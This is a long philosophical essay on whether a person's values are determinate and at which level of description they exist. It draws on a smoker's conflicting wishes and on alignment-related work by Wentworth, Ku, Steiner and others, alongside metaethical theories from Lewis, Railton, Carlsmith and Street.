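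Steiner questioned the comparison because people have no such line of code. In the same exchange, he pointed out that an idealised agent could identify its values as whatever its program lists as values. A person has to identify hers by how they affect her behaviour, so she must first decide what counts as her behaviour. He later wrote that "Humans don't have our values written in Fortran on the inside of our skulls".

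Wentworth's phrase refers to one thing because he typed that thing in. "Her values" has no such history, and a phrase can clearly belong to one level of description without picking out one thing there. "The largest city in the world" is about cities, not bricks, but which city it refers to depends on whether we count the people inside the legal boundary or in the whole built-up area. Similarly, "what she values" is a psychological phrase, but it could refer to her choices, her statements or the wishes she endorses.

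Wentworth does allow for inner conflict, since he thinks a person's values probably form a partial order, which leaves some pairs of options unranked. We can represent a partial order as a committee of agents, each with a complete ranking, that puts one option above another only when every member agrees. If one member of the smoker's committee prefers the cigarette and another prefers to abstain, she ranks neither above the other. That would be a definite fact about her, and it is close to what her friends mean when they say she is torn. But someone still has to decide which agents belong on the committee, and whether a ten-minute urge counts as much as a wish she has had for years.

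Even the code doesn't fully determine what the robot wants. Suppose a wiring fault reverses the signals to its motors, so that it always does whatever its utility function scores lowest. "The function I programmed" still refers to the same lines of code, but one could reasonably say that the robot now wants the opposite of what they describe.

It can also be unclear what a value refers to, even when it is written in code. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth observes that people mostly value things they infer, such as trees and other people's happiness, rather than the light and sound that reach them, and that they want these things to be real. Someone who hopes that a friend missing for ten years has had a happy life would not be satisfied with merely believing it. But people are sometimes wrong about what exists. If a man wants ghosts to be happy and there are no ghosts, it is hard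 to say what would satisfy him, and the same is true of a robot programmed to value the happiness of ghosts. Wentworth's pointers problem is the general question of which things in the world, if any, correspond to the things in someone's picture of it.

The smoker has a mild version of this problem. She wants to be free of cigarettes, but she has never considered whether someone who has quit and still dreams about smoking every night is free.

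### Desires as roles

Functionalists hold that a state is a desire because of the role it plays, not because of what it is made of. If they are right, psychology is privileged regardless of how anyone uses the word "values", because describing those roles is how we specify what a person's desires are. A chemical description specifies only what happens to play the roles in that person.

June Ku's MetaEthical.AI is an unusually explicit attempt to turn this idea into a procedure. In *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, Ku assumes unlimited computing power and a complete low-level causal model of the world, including the adult human brains in it. The procedure first finds the decision algorithm that a brain implements. This algorithm has states such as "is 90% confident that smoking will help" and "prefers relief to craving", and a rule for getting from those states to a decision.

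To link the two, we need a translation *f* from brain states to states of the algorithm. Ku's outline in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* requires two routes to give the same result. We can let the brain run for a moment and then translate, or translate first and then let the algorithm run. If T is the step that the brain takes from state *b*, and D is the step that the algorithm takes, then:

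f(T(b)) = D(f(b))

At nine o'clock, the smoker's brain is in a state that translates as wanting relief and thinking a cigarette will bring it. The algorithm goes from that want and belief to a decision to light one. The brain itself changes to a new state according to the laws of physics. If the translation is right, this new state translates as that same decision.

The equation has to hold for everything that could happen to the brain, not just for what does happen. Otherwise someone could list the states a rock passes through and match them to the steps of any decision. The philosopher David Chalmers, whose account of computation Ku draws on, required something similar to avoid this problem. In the smoker's case, the translation must also correctly describe what she would do if the packet were empty or her sister walked in.

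Several algorithms may pass this test. Ku prefers one that summarises the brain's workings compactly, has consistent probabilities, takes sensible means to its ends, and explains as much of the brain as possible. Ku then gives the algorithm's symbols a meaning, starting from sensations and building up to their causes.

The last step goes from what the person wants now to what she would want by her own best standards. Ku assumes that the algorithm includes higher-order preferences about what to value and how to decide. A person's rational utility function is the one she would arrive at by deciding better according to those preferences, without "unrelated distortions". A distortion is any change in her values that doesn't come from satisfying her higher-order preferences, such as one caused by noise or a chance association. Because brains are messy, Ku would simulate many ways the person might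 develop and combine the results, giving the most weight to the future selves who decide best by her standards, remain most like her, and are most likely to come about.

If a smoker thinks about her cough and concludes that her health matters more than she had admitted, her future self's view counts heavily in determining what she values. But if a new pill makes someone love gambling, that future self's view counts for very little.

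A reader objected that one person's bias may be another's taste, and that much of what makes people unique lies in their distortions. Ku replied that she doesn't measure people against a norm that all agents share, and mostly doesn't believe in such norms. In her view, each person's own higher-order standards determine what counts as a distortion in that person. This is a fair answer to the charge of imposing an outside norm, but it gives higher-order preferences an authority that Watson thought Frankfurt had never justified.

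Nobody could run the procedure. Ku says almost all of it is computable in principle, though the time required would be absurd. Still, showing that a complete physical description determines a person's desires would be an achievement.

Steiner objected that a perfect physical predictor would have no use for Ku's explanation. He would ask such a predictor to "model me according to my own standards for intentionality". Ku can reply that the predictor's needs are irrelevant, because whether the two routes agree is a mathematical fact that Dennett's Martians could check even if they had no reason to.

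That seems right, and it improves on the claim that desires exist because they are useful to slow thinkers. But Ku's procedure begins by looking for decision algorithms. Someone who looked for feedback loops in the same brain would find those too, by equally mathematical criteria. Ku's preferences among algorithms also need weights. If one algorithm is more compact and another makes the smoker more rational, the physics doesn't determine which is better. The procedure therefore privileges psychology for anyone who has already asked what she *wants*, as Steiner does in the request to the predictor.

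### What another observer would notice

Wentworth also gives a reason to think that the level doesn't depend only on what we ask. He says the concept of a tree picks out a pattern that occurs in many places. An alien with a very different picture of the world could still notice that it could learn about one tree by examining another. According to his natural abstraction hypothesis, some summaries of the world are "natural", meaning that a wide variety of learners would end up using them.

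Unlike Lewis's naturalness, naturalness in this sense doesn't depend on closeness to physics. "Tree" would take very long to define in terms of particles, but it may be one of the first words a visitor learns. If "wants to quit" is like "tree", the smoker's friends have noticed something real that anyone could notice.

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that learners share concepts almost entirely because the learners are alike. For example, a system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept of blue. Goals matter too, as the post shows with an imaginary game on a grid of 36 squares, each black or white. A player scores a point for every black square in the top half and every white square in the bottom half. With plenty of memory, the player can store a separate instruction for each square and needs no general concepts. If it has to keep its program short, it will probably use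 the concepts "top half" and "bottom half". If the scoring instead rewards a black centre and a white rim, a player with the same view of the grid and the same memory will use "centre" and "rim".

In the discussion that followed, a defender of the hypothesis agreed that learners need to live in roughly the same environment, but not that they need similar goals. If capable learners with different goals failed to converge, he said, that would be one of the clearest refutations of the hypothesis. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, yet they acquired both concepts as their abilities grew. A learner that can do only one thing may need only a few of the natural abstractions, while one that can pursue almost any goal will need nearly all of them. On this view, the players of the grid game are too limited to be a fair test.

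A very capable alien in the smoker's town would probably learn that she wants to quit, because this would help it predict that she will buy patches, cross the road to avoid the tobacconist and be in a bad mood on Tuesday. It would also help the alien predict other people, since her doctor offers her appointments and the chemist stocks patches because they think that smokers want to stop. A concept that influential people use is worth learning for that reason alone. The alien would also have to learn about star signs, because they predict who will read which horoscope, but this wouldn't show that star signs affect anyone's character. Convergence is therefore better evidence that a concept is useful for predicting people than that the claims people make with it are true.

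Steiner's objection is the title of a 2022 post, "One problem with natural abstractions is there's too many of them". The alien would learn that the smoker wants to quit, but also that she smokes after meals, keeps her nicotine within a certain range, says one thing to her sister and another to her colleagues, and disowns some of her urges. All of these are compact patterns that help to predict something. If being natural is enough to qualify a description, the chemical one also qualifies.

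One reply is that naturalness comes in degrees. A concept is more natural if more learners pick it up, with efficient learners given more weight, and if it fits simply into the best descriptions of the world. The many abstractions of a person could then be ranked by naturalness, and the most natural one might be what fixes the person's values.

The problem is identifying which one that is. The reply itself discusses "ideal values", the human values that well-informed people would be happy for a powerful system to pursue. Its guess is that these are not the most natural abstraction in the area, and that learners would instead find something like the smallest set of hidden factors behind them. A commenter responded that this appears to concede Steiner's point. If learners would converge on a related concept, looking for the most natural one doesn't lead to the values we wanted.

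The commenter seems to be right, unless someone can show how to recover the values from the neighbouring concept. Similarly, a ranking by naturalness could easily put the smoker's habit above her wish to stop. The number of cigarettes she buys is easy to learn and matters to shops, tobacco companies and the tax office, while far fewer observers have any use for knowing that she regrets smoking.

### Why the packet went in the bin

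Suppose the smoker wakes up on Monday determined to stop, and throws a full packet into the bin. Most people would say she did it because she wanted to quit. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed an argument that threatens this explanation:

1. Some neural event in her was enough to make her arm move as it did.
2. If that event was enough, nothing else that was going on at the time caused the movement, unless it had two separate causes, as when two bullets hit a man at once.
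3. Her wish to quit is not identical to that neural event, because other neural events could have underlain the same wish.
4. So her wish did not cause the movement.

Kim responded to the argument by giving up the third step for states like beliefs and desires, rather than concluding that wishes do nothing. He held that her wish is whatever physical state plays the role of that wish in her, so its power to move her arm is the power of that physical state. On this view, a neuroscientist who wants to know what moves her arm should look at the neurons.

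Stephen Yablo attacked the second step in "Mental Causation" (1992) with the example of a pigeon called Sophie. She has learned to peck at red things, and she pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle's being scarlet was enough to make her peck, but she would have pecked at crimson too, so it is more accurate to say that she pecked because the triangle was red. Yablo's principle is that a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning it should include what the effect required and leave out what made no difference.

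Christian List and Peter Menzies made the idea more exact in 2009. In their account, C makes a difference to E if two things are true:

- If C occurs, E occurs.
- If C does not occur, E does not occur.

To test the second condition, we imagine the smallest change to the world that removes C. If we remove the smoker's wish to quit, the packet stays in her bag. If we instead remove the exact neural event, the smallest change is that a few neurons fire slightly differently, so she still wants to quit and the packet still goes in the bin. Her wish therefore made the difference, rather than the exact neural event, although that event was enough to produce the movement.

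The philosopher of science James Woodward found a real case in research on monkeys. The researchers recorded a group of cells in a region of the parietal cortex and could predict from their combined activity where a monkey intended to reach. Many different patterns of firing in individual cells can produce the same combined activity, and the monkey would have reached for the same place whichever of them had occurred.

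List and Menzies don't claim that the cause is always at the higher level. Some effects depend on exactly how the brain realises a wish. If a scanner was recording the smoker's cortex as she reached for the bin, a different neural realisation of the same wish would have changed the detailed reading, so the neural event is what made the difference to it. We have to find out for each effect which level contains the cause.

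A defender of Kim could say that this result depends on how we describe the effect. "She threw the packet away" is an everyday description, so we should expect an everyday cause to fit it. If we ask why her hand followed one exact path, the neurons are the better answer. The defender could also broaden the neural cause to cover every brain state that would underlie a wish to quit. That broader cause passes the test as well as the wish does. But these brain states have nothing obvious in common except that they underlie a wish to quit, so the defender would be using psychology to choose them.

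The causal argument does show that talk of wishes is more than a convenience. If List and Menzies are right, an explanation that left out the wish would miss what made the difference to whether the packet ended up in the bin or in her bag.

The test is much less helpful for finding her values, because many other things pass it too. Her craving made a difference to whether she smoked on Sunday night. Nicotine patches help some people stop smoking, so the level of nicotine in her blood can also make a difference. For some of the people with Parkinson's disease who took up gambling, taking a dopamine agonist made a difference. The test attributes some effects to each level, and at the psychological level it doesn't distinguish her craving from her resolution.

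### Tests for an agent

Another way to defend a level would be to show that a system counts as an agent only at that level. Wentworth became interested in agency partly because of the bacterium *E. coli*. As he explains in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, sensor molecules on its surface carry more phosphate groups while the sugar around it is increasing and fewer while it is decreasing. If the sugar concentration holds steady, the number returns to its usual level. The bacterium keeps swimming while the sugar is increasing, and otherwise stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Biologists describe it as gathering information and pursuing sugar, but their equations contain only chemical reactions and feedback. Wentworth knows of no method for deriving the goal from the equations. He expects one exists, because the biologists' intuition must come from somewhere.

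Laurent Orseau and colleagues proposed a test in *Agents and Devices* (2018), which turns Dennett's stances into a calculation. A "device" description says directly what a system does in response to each input. An "agent" description gives a goal and derives the behaviour from it. An observer works out how probable the behaviour is on each kind of description and then applies Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) × P(agent) / P(behaviour)

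Suppose that an object's path across a grid has a probability of 1 in 50 under the agent descriptions and 1 in 1,000 under the device descriptions. An observer who was undecided should now be about 95% confident that the object is an agent, while one who started at 1% should be about 17% confident. Both calculations are correct, and Orseau and colleagues call their definition of agency relative. More observation will usually bring the two observers closer together. But the calculation requires a grid and a list of possible moves, so someone has to choose a level of description first.

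Zachary Kenton and colleagues propose a causal test for agency. Roughly, an agent is a system that would behave differently if its actions affected the world differently. Like the example of the diver's rebreather, this test separates some aims from by-products. If cigarettes stopped relieving her cravings, the smoker would sooner or later stop lighting them. However, Kenton and colleagues say the result depends on which variables the causal model includes. We may find an agent if the variables include "cigarette" and "craving", and may not if they include only the positions of molecules.

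Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, generalise the point. They use a common definition of an agent as something that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to pursue that goal. They argue that applying any of these conditions requires a choice by the observer. A man feeling his way with a stick can count the stick as part of himself or as part of his surroundings. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on the choice of causal variables, as Kenton and colleagues found. An observer could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C has the goal of doing so, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Whether a fixed rule for responding to inputs is adaptive depends on whether we count every change in its output or only changes in the rule.

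Abel and colleagues call these choices a reference frame, by analogy with physics, and say that they are arbitrary. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof and a precise definition of a frame to future work. They make a good case that the choices are necessary, but not that they are arbitrary. A train's speed also depends on the frame, but it has a definite speed relative to the platform, and passengers have good reasons to care about that speed. Physics also has a rule for converting that speed into any other frame, whereas nobody has a rule for converting a chemist's description of the smoker's values into her sister's. Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive or explanatory power might be used to select a frame, which would bring back the trade-off between simplicity and fit.

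Choosing a level also doesn't guarantee that we will find an agent there. Wentworth's second example is a financial market. A dealer can exploit someone with inconsistent preferences by leading her through a series of trades, each of which she welcomes, that leaves her with less than she started with. A standard argument in economics suggests that anything immune to such exploitation must behave as if it were maximising a utility function. An ideal market is immune but need not have a utility function.

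A market's preferences can depend on its history. Suppose Ann always keeps two-thirds of her wealth in Apple shares and one-third in Google shares, and Ben does the reverse. Together they hold 150 shares of each company. If they are equally rich, the Apple shares are worth as much in total as the Google shares, so one Apple share trades for one Google share. If earlier trades have left Ann with nearly all the wealth, an Apple share is worth nearly two Google shares. The market holds the same shares in both cases but will accept different trades. Ann and Ben each have consistent preferences, but no single ranking of shareholdings describes the two of them together.

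An observer who treated this market as one investor would make mistakes whatever his purposes, so which levels have values isn't entirely up to the observer. This supports the view that levels differ in more than convenience, but it doesn't necessarily support the everyday description of the smoker. If a day without cigarettes strengthens her resolve and a single lapse weakens it for a week, her preference will depend on whether she resisted or lapsed last time. Parts of her might then have stable rankings even though she as a whole has none.

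### Hard to find, or not there

One could accept all this and still reject Steiner's conclusion. In *Goodhart*, he lists what an inference about someone's preferences depends on: the state of her environment, which physical system we take to be her, how we make inferences from that system, how we resolve inconsistencies, and how we extend the result to new situations. A commenter objected that all of these concern inference. It is obvious that no set of beliefs and desires fits a person perfectly. Steiner needs the stronger claim that none fits well enough to be the right one, and a list of difficulties in finding the right set does not establish that claim.

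Steiner answered that he was mainly attacking the assumption that people have a utility function we could use to judge a machine's results. The commenter still found it confusing to call the assumption wrong for being hard to apply. He added that a warning about proxies doesn't need the assumption to be true, because if a proxy can lead us astray even when we want something definite, we are no safer when we don't.

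One item on Steiner's list, the state of the environment, is a matter of missing information, and the commenter is plainly right about it, because a fact can exist without anyone knowing it. But more information would not settle which physical system counts as the person, such as whether Mr B.'s love of Johnny Cash belonged to him or to him plus a stimulator. Nor would it settle how to resolve inconsistencies. The smoker's friend may know everything she thought at nine o'clock and at ten, and still have to decide how to weigh the earlier thoughts against the later ones.

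He could insist that there is a correct weighting that nobody can discover. Some philosophers, most prominently Timothy Williamson, take this view of vague words. They think a man stops being bald at an exact number of hairs, although we can't know that number. The view is consistent and keeps ordinary logic simple. But most people find it hard to believe in a boundary that nothing in our use of "bald" seems to fix, and a hidden correct weighting of the smoker's wishes is no easier to believe in.

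We can give up the hidden weighting and still say that the smoker has values. It is unclear exactly where Mount Everest ends, but the summit is part of it wherever we draw the line. Similarly, reasonable psychological readings of the smoker may differ on how much she values a cigarette after dinner, but all of them must include that she doesn't want lung cancer and does want her sister to be well. The third premise is therefore too strong, because a chemical description doesn't have an equal claim to describe what she values. The premise remains plausible when applied only to the choice between psychological readings. There it casts doubt on the idea of a single complete set of true values, but not on her love for her sister.

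## What the choice of level means for metaethics

A sadist values other people's pain, but hardly anyone concludes that this pain is valuable. Still, according to many theories in metaethics, the study of what claims about value are about and what makes them true, what people value has some bearing on what is valuable. If it never did, the argument against true values would matter little to ethics.

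Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, uses the example of David Hume's "sensible knave", who cheats whenever it pays. The knave understands justice. His schemes depend on telling just people from those who only seem just, and he can admit that his own attitude is unjust and ask why that should matter to him. Describing what he values is therefore different from judging him by a standard that he recognises but doesn't care about. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, make a similar distinction for people deciding what artificial systems should aim at. Such systems could aim to satisfy human preferences, though Dale and Saad point out that some humans are sociopaths and sadists, or they could aim to benefit all sentient beings.

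Suppose several psychological readings of the smoker are equally acceptable. If what is good for her depends on what she values, then her good is also unsettled, at least where the readings differ. If it depends on something else, her friend may be able to work out what is good for her without choosing a reading.

### What we are disposed to value

David Lewis, who asked how physical facts could make it true that Karl wants something, defines a value in *Dispositional theories of value* (1989) as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. He notes that this leaves five questions open: what sort of attitude valuing is, what sort of thing can be a value, which conditions are ideal, who "we" are, and whether the definition holds necessarily. He answers the first by saying that to value something is to desire to desire it. He takes conditions to be ideal when we imagine the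 thing as fully as we can.

Lewis already chooses a level when he reduces facts about value to facts about psychology. In his theory, nicotine matters only as a possible cause of the smoker's attitudes. He also makes a choice within psychology by identifying valuing with second-order desire. The smoker desires a cigarette but wishes she didn't, so on his account she values stopping. An economist who accepted the rest of his definition but identified valuing with choosing would conclude that she values smoking. Lewis's choice is attractive, but it relies on second-order desires having an authority that Watson thought nobody had explained.

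The word "we" also causes trouble, because people may not respond alike. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, describes this as a recurring problem for theories of this kind. If people's responses differ, perhaps nothing is a value, or perhaps things are values only for some people. Lewis denies that different things would have been values if we had been differently disposed, but he admits that his theory comes "too close for comfort" to implying it. The problem of differing responses arises even for the smoker alone if she is disposed to value one thing at nine in the evening and another at ten.

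### Lonnie and the glass of milk

Body chemistry plays a larger part in Railton's theory. His example is Lonnie, a traveller in a foreign country who feels miserable and craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, though he can't tell from how he feels. Milk would upset his stomach and worsen his dehydration. Clear fluids would help, but he doesn't want them.

Railton imagines an improved version of Lonnie, called Lonnie-Plus, who knows everything about Lonnie and his surroundings and makes no mistakes about how to achieve his ends. We ask Lonnie-Plus what he would want himself to want if he were about to take Lonnie's place, rather than what he wants for himself now, because his situation is so different from Lonnie's. He would probably want to want clear fluids. For Railton, something is good for a person, in a non-moral sense, if it would satisfy an interest that the person's improved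 self would recognise in this way.

Railton holds that Lonnie has an interest in clear fluids because of certain facts, such as his dehydration, the effects of milk, his tastes and how far they could change. Railton calls these facts the reduction basis. Lonnie-Plus would rely on these facts in choosing clear fluids for Lonnie, but his choice isn't what makes the fluids good for Lonnie. Railton compares the reduction basis to the physics of radioactive decay. An ideally informed physicist might be one-fifth confident that a sample of uranium will decay at a certain rate. The physical facts, rather than her confidence, make the probability one fifth, and they also explain why she is right.

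Interests of this kind can help explain what happens to people. Another traveller, Tad, is in the same state as Lonnie but wants clear fluids, drinks them and feels better. Lonnie drinks the milk and feels worse. Then he notices a sign for 7-Up, drinks several bottles because the taste reminds him of home, and feels much better the next morning. After a few more trips like this, he wants clear drinks whenever he feels ill abroad, and he may never know why. Railton thinks trial and error often brings people's wants closer to their interests, but he warns that it becomes less reliable when the link between an action and its results is indirect. For example, a cigarette relieves the smoker's craving within minutes and may harm her lungs decades later, so experience has moved her wants away from her interests.

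### Does the body overrule the mind?

A doctor who measured Lonnie's fluids would know better than Lonnie what he should drink, given that he wants to feel better. But suppose another traveller is equally dehydrated because he is keeping a religious fast, and would keep it even if he knew everything Lonnie-Plus knows. The two men's kidneys and stomachs could be in the same condition. On Railton's theory, a drink would still be good for Lonnie but might not, on balance, be good for the man who is fasting, because they care about different things. Lonnie's dehydration counts against milk because he wants to feel better and is wrong about how to do it, so physiology helps determine what is good for him but doesn't supply his aim.

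One could object that the other man's faith must also be somewhere in his physical state. Railton would agree, since he thinks a person's interests supervene on natural and social facts. But this doesn't make the physical description a rival to the psychological one. Railton's example is valence, the number of bonds an atom can form. Physicists explained valence by the structure of atoms, and chemists didn't conclude that there was no such thing or that they should stop using it in explanations.

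The level problem returns when we try to construct Smoker-Plus. She needs full information about the smoker's lungs, about withdrawal, and about how pleasant the next ten thousand cigarettes would be. She must also be faultless at pursuing the smoker's ends, so we have to know what those ends are. If smoking after dinner is a failure of self-control, Smoker-Plus will want the smoker to stop. If it is one of the things the smoker values most, Smoker-Plus may want her to continue. We can't settle which it is by observing the smoker's behaviour and preferring simple explanations, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems show. So we would need to know the smoker's values before we could construct the adviser who was supposed to tell us what is good for her.

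Railton recognises part of this difficulty. In a footnote, he says that if we can attribute beliefs and desires only by being charitable, explanations that use them may not be fully empirical. He thinks philosophers can solve this problem but doesn't try to do so there. He also gives two reasons to expect an improved self to have fairly definite wants. We often know how a small change in someone's beliefs would alter his desires, and a large change might be a series of small ones. People with similar beliefs also tend to have similar desires, so fixing all of someone's beliefs might fix most of his desires. Railton says that each argument depends on a condition that may not hold. The first works only if the order in which a person learns things makes no difference in the end.

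### Which ideal self?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith suspects that the choice of level makes a difference. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith 2021) examines the view that things are valuable for a person because an idealised version of her would have certain attitudes towards them. This is close to Railton's theory, except that on this view the ideal self's attitudes make the thing valuable.

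If a robot's goal is written in its code, as in Wentworth's example, someone could give the robot more knowledge and intelligence without changing the goal, and be sure that its values were preserved. Carlsmith, like Steiner, assumes that people have no such code. On that assumption, idealisation has to produce a person's values instead of preserving them, and different ways of idealising her may produce different values.

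One of his examples is a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods and no direct errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. If the altruist's ideal self must have all the relevant information, it is unclear whether that self should have read the novel. The altruist would now call the conversion brainwashing, but after reading the novel he would call it an insight.

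The order of learning could matter for the smoker in the same way. One ideal version of her might spend a year on a lung ward and then learn what smoking is like at its most enjoyable, while another does the same things in the opposite order. If early experiences affect how she responds to later ones, the two versions could still disagree about the cigarette after dinner, even though they have the same information.

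An ideal self could also become too strange to trust. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose favourite world consists of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. This being says the pattern is "kind of like happiness", and that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith would agree if he went through the same process, but the same is true of the altruist and the novel.

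We could let a person's own attitudes decide which idealisation counts. But her present attitudes may conflict about this too, and it isn't obvious why her opinions about procedures should outrank everything else she cares about. If we consult her ideal attitudes instead, we have to know which ideal self to ask. Requiring the ideal self to approve of the process that produced it doesn't help, because that test is too easy to pass. Someone whom a brainwasher has taught to love paperclips may well approve of the brainwashing. *Analytical Dispositionalism and Practical Reason* raises a related question in a note, about whether people's responses in favourable circumstances also determine which circumstances are favourable. If they don't, a theory meant to avoid a mysterious independent standard of value may need one after all.

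Carlsmith considers the reply that some indeterminacy is harmless, as it is with baldness. His plausible ideal selves may disagree about a lot, but few if any of them would want to spend their lives eating bricks. The smoker's plausible ideal selves probably agree that she should avoid lung cancer. Carlsmith thinks that she has to choose where they differ, and that her choice partly creates the self whose values were in question.

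That seems a good description of someone deciding to become a non-smoker. It is less useful to her friend, who can't make the choice for her and wants to know whether to leave her cigarettes on the table.

### What counts as a standpoint

Constructivists also think that value depends on valuers. Sharon Street, the best-known recent defender of the view, came to it partly through an argument about evolution. As Dale and Saad describe it, Street argued in 2006 that natural selection had greatly influenced our values, and that there is no reason to think knowing independent truths about value would have helped our ancestors reproduce. If such truths exist, it would be a remarkable coincidence for our values to match them. Dale and Saad illustrate this kind of argument with someone who believes baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that he was given a pill designed to make him believe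 it. He is no longer justified in holding the belief, even if it happens to be true.

Street avoids the coincidence by making moral facts depend on attitudes, much as facts about etiquette do. On this view, the moral facts are those that a certain procedure would construct from people's actual moral stances. The drawback is that a great deal then depends on which stances people have, and on what has a stance at all.

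Street's later work gives part of an answer. She argues that someone who claims to value an end, but sees no reason to take the means she knows it requires, doesn't really value it. This excludes most of the chemical candidates. A pancreas, for example, regulates glucose without seeing anything as a reason. *The Primacy of the Passions* similarly proposes that value consists in "the order and structure reflection and deliberation impose upon desire". This also excludes dopamine levels, since they don't deliberate.

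The smoker's craving is harder to exclude. At nine o'clock, she sees the fact that the shop sells cigarettes as a reason to walk there. At ten, she sees a reason to throw the rest of the packet away. Both times she has an end and takes the means to it. A constructivist could treat these as one muddled standpoint or as two clear ones, and his conclusions about her values may depend on which he picks. He could count only the more reflective standpoint as hers, which would favour the smoker at ten. But then her attitudes haven't settled the matter by themselves, because he has also relied on a view about which of them should determine her values.

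### If value does not depend on us

Robust realists reject attempts to build value out of attitudes. *The despair of normative realism bot* describes a version of this view on which there are facts about what we should do or value in addition to all the facts about the natural world. Kirwin, in *Value realism and idiosyncrasy*, holds that valuable things are valuable in themselves and that we discover their value. On views like these, the smoker's health may matter whether we describe her as a set of molecules, a brain or a person with regrets, and it may matter just as much if she is confused about what she wants.

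Most realists still leave room for people's own aims. Kirwin quotes Thomas Nagel, who thought that most of what we pursue is optional and has value for us only because of the interest we take in it. If one person likes vanilla ice cream and another prefers peanut butter, it would be odd to say that one of them is mistaken.

Many realists also think we should respect people's wishes about their own lives, including unwise ones. A friend with this view might be certain that the smoker's lungs matter more than her evenings, but he would still need to know whether hiding her cigarettes would help her do what she wants or overrule her. He can follow Williams and interpret her using facts about what she has reason to want, but he then risks finding that her wishes always agree with his own view of what is good for her, in which case there would be little point in respecting them.

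### Choosing a description as taking a side

Expressivists think that when we call something good, we express an attitude rather than describe a fact. They could say the same about the claim that a smoker really values quitting. Someone who makes this claim may be siding with her wish to quit over her wish to smoke, not reporting a further fact about her. That would explain how her friend and a tobacco salesman could agree on every fact about her behaviour and brain and still disagree about her values.

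The difficulty is explaining why each thinks the other is *wrong*. In *Dispositional Theories of Value*, a companion to Lewis's paper of the same title, Smith (1989) gives the example of a man who loves his home city, Leningrad. He may dislike Berliners, but it would be absurd for him to think they are mistaken in not wanting to live in Leningrad. Smith argues that moral disapproval is different because it implies that the other person has missed something. He therefore defines a right act as one that a person would desire to do if he deliberated according to valid principles of reason. One candidate principle is that being able to relieve someone's pain counts in favour of doing so.

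If there are such principles, they apply to all rational creatures, so Smith's theory of rightness depends much less than Lewis's on anyone's actual desires. Smith accepts that if there are none, all claims that an act is right are strictly speaking false, unless we revise the concept of rightness. The expressivist Simon Blackburn, whom Smith quotes, scorns the search for such principles. He calls a proof that nasty people are unreasonable "the holy grail of moral philosophy", and thinks moral considerations move us only because of desires we must take for granted.

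When the salesman points to the smoker's receipts and says that she obviously values cigarettes, her friend thinks he is mistaken because he has ignored her regret. The friend doesn't think that both of them are right from where they stand, like a man from Leningrad and a Berliner. An expressivist could answer that we naturally call opposing attitudes mistaken when we hold our own firmly enough. This is plausible when two descriptions fit a person equally well, but much less plausible as an account of every choice between descriptions. Some descriptions, such as the one on which Ella thought the bullets were chocolates, don't fit the person whatever anyone's attitudes are.

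### In what sense is the choice normative?

Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that an observer needs normative assumptions to get from behaviour to values. One could build an argument on this that the choice between descriptions is a moral one:

1. Everything the smoker would do, together with a preference for simplicity, does not settle what she values.
2. If anything settles it, that must be a further assumption.
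3. An assumption that goes beyond the evidence in this way is normative.
4. So to say what she values is to make a moral judgement.

The word "normative" changes its meaning between the third step and the fourth. In the third, it means only "not given by the data", which is true of many assumptions that aren't moral. The friend who assumes that she is as impatient about cigarettes as she is about cards goes beyond what he has observed, but he doesn't make a judgement about right and wrong. Neither does a programmer who chooses a language for measuring simplicity. The missing assumption could also come from a theory about what the word "desire" refers to, from facts about how her brain reaches decisions, or from standards of rationality, all of which people can argue about without discussing ethics.

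The argument is stronger if we consider what the description is for. Armstrong and Mindermann's readings predict the same behaviour but imply different ways of helping the smoker. For her friend, choosing a reading is part of deciding how to treat her, which is an ethical decision in the ordinary sense. A wholesaler deciding how many cigarettes to order can use any of the readings, and his choice has no ethical significance.

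This creates a problem for theories that base value on desire. Lewis and Railton wanted to explain value using facts about people that don't already include facts about value. If we have to decide which of the smoker's wishes *ought* to count before we can say what she values, the explanation is incomplete. A defender could reply that judging which wishes count is different from judging what she should do. We might need only a modest principle to find out what she values, such as that long-standing wishes count for more than brief ones, and could then learn from her values that she should take up swimming. This reply is fair and may be enough for Railton's purposes in easy cases like Lonnie's. But the modest principle is still a judgement about what should count, and the theory hasn't explained what makes it correct.

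### Letting her say how to be described

Steiner accepts that the choice of level goes beyond the data. In *Goodhart*, he proposes that a machine should learn how people want to be modelled, rather than derive its way of modelling them from principles that have nothing to do with them. These wishes are meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences or about how others should identify those preferences. Steiner thinks it is fine for people to want a machine to reason about them in a particular way, even if they have no deep justification for it.

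The smoker has such wishes. She would be annoyed to learn that her friend thinks of her as a device for regulating nicotine, and almost as annoyed if he inferred her values from her receipts. She wants him to see her as someone who is trying to stop and sometimes fails. On Steiner's proposal, her wish gives him a good reason to see her that way.

The obvious objection is that the proposal is circular. Her meta-preferences are preferences, so her friend needs a way of modelling her before he can find out what they are. Suppose she tells him, "Don't judge what I want by what I do." If he already uses the ordinary reading, he takes this as a sincere request and keeps using that reading. If he starts from the matching reading, on which she values whatever she does, he concludes only that she valued making the remark, and he sees no reason to change his approach. The test therefore rules out neither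 reading, and Carlsmith's complaint about ideal selves that approve of themselves applies here too.

Steiner calls the proposal self-referential but thinks this is acceptable, because he denies that the smoker has true values to find. He hopes only to end up somewhere in "the fuzzy blob of values that can be imputed to us". Someone searching for her true values could not accept a method that gives back roughly what they put in, but Steiner needs only a sensible starting point and a way to correct it. The smoker's friend has both, since he already understands most of what she says and can use that to discover where he has misunderstood her. People learn their first language in much the same way. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, a reader makes a similar suggestion about idealisation, taking small steps and having each one approve the next. The reader admits that even the simplest steps involve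 value judgements.

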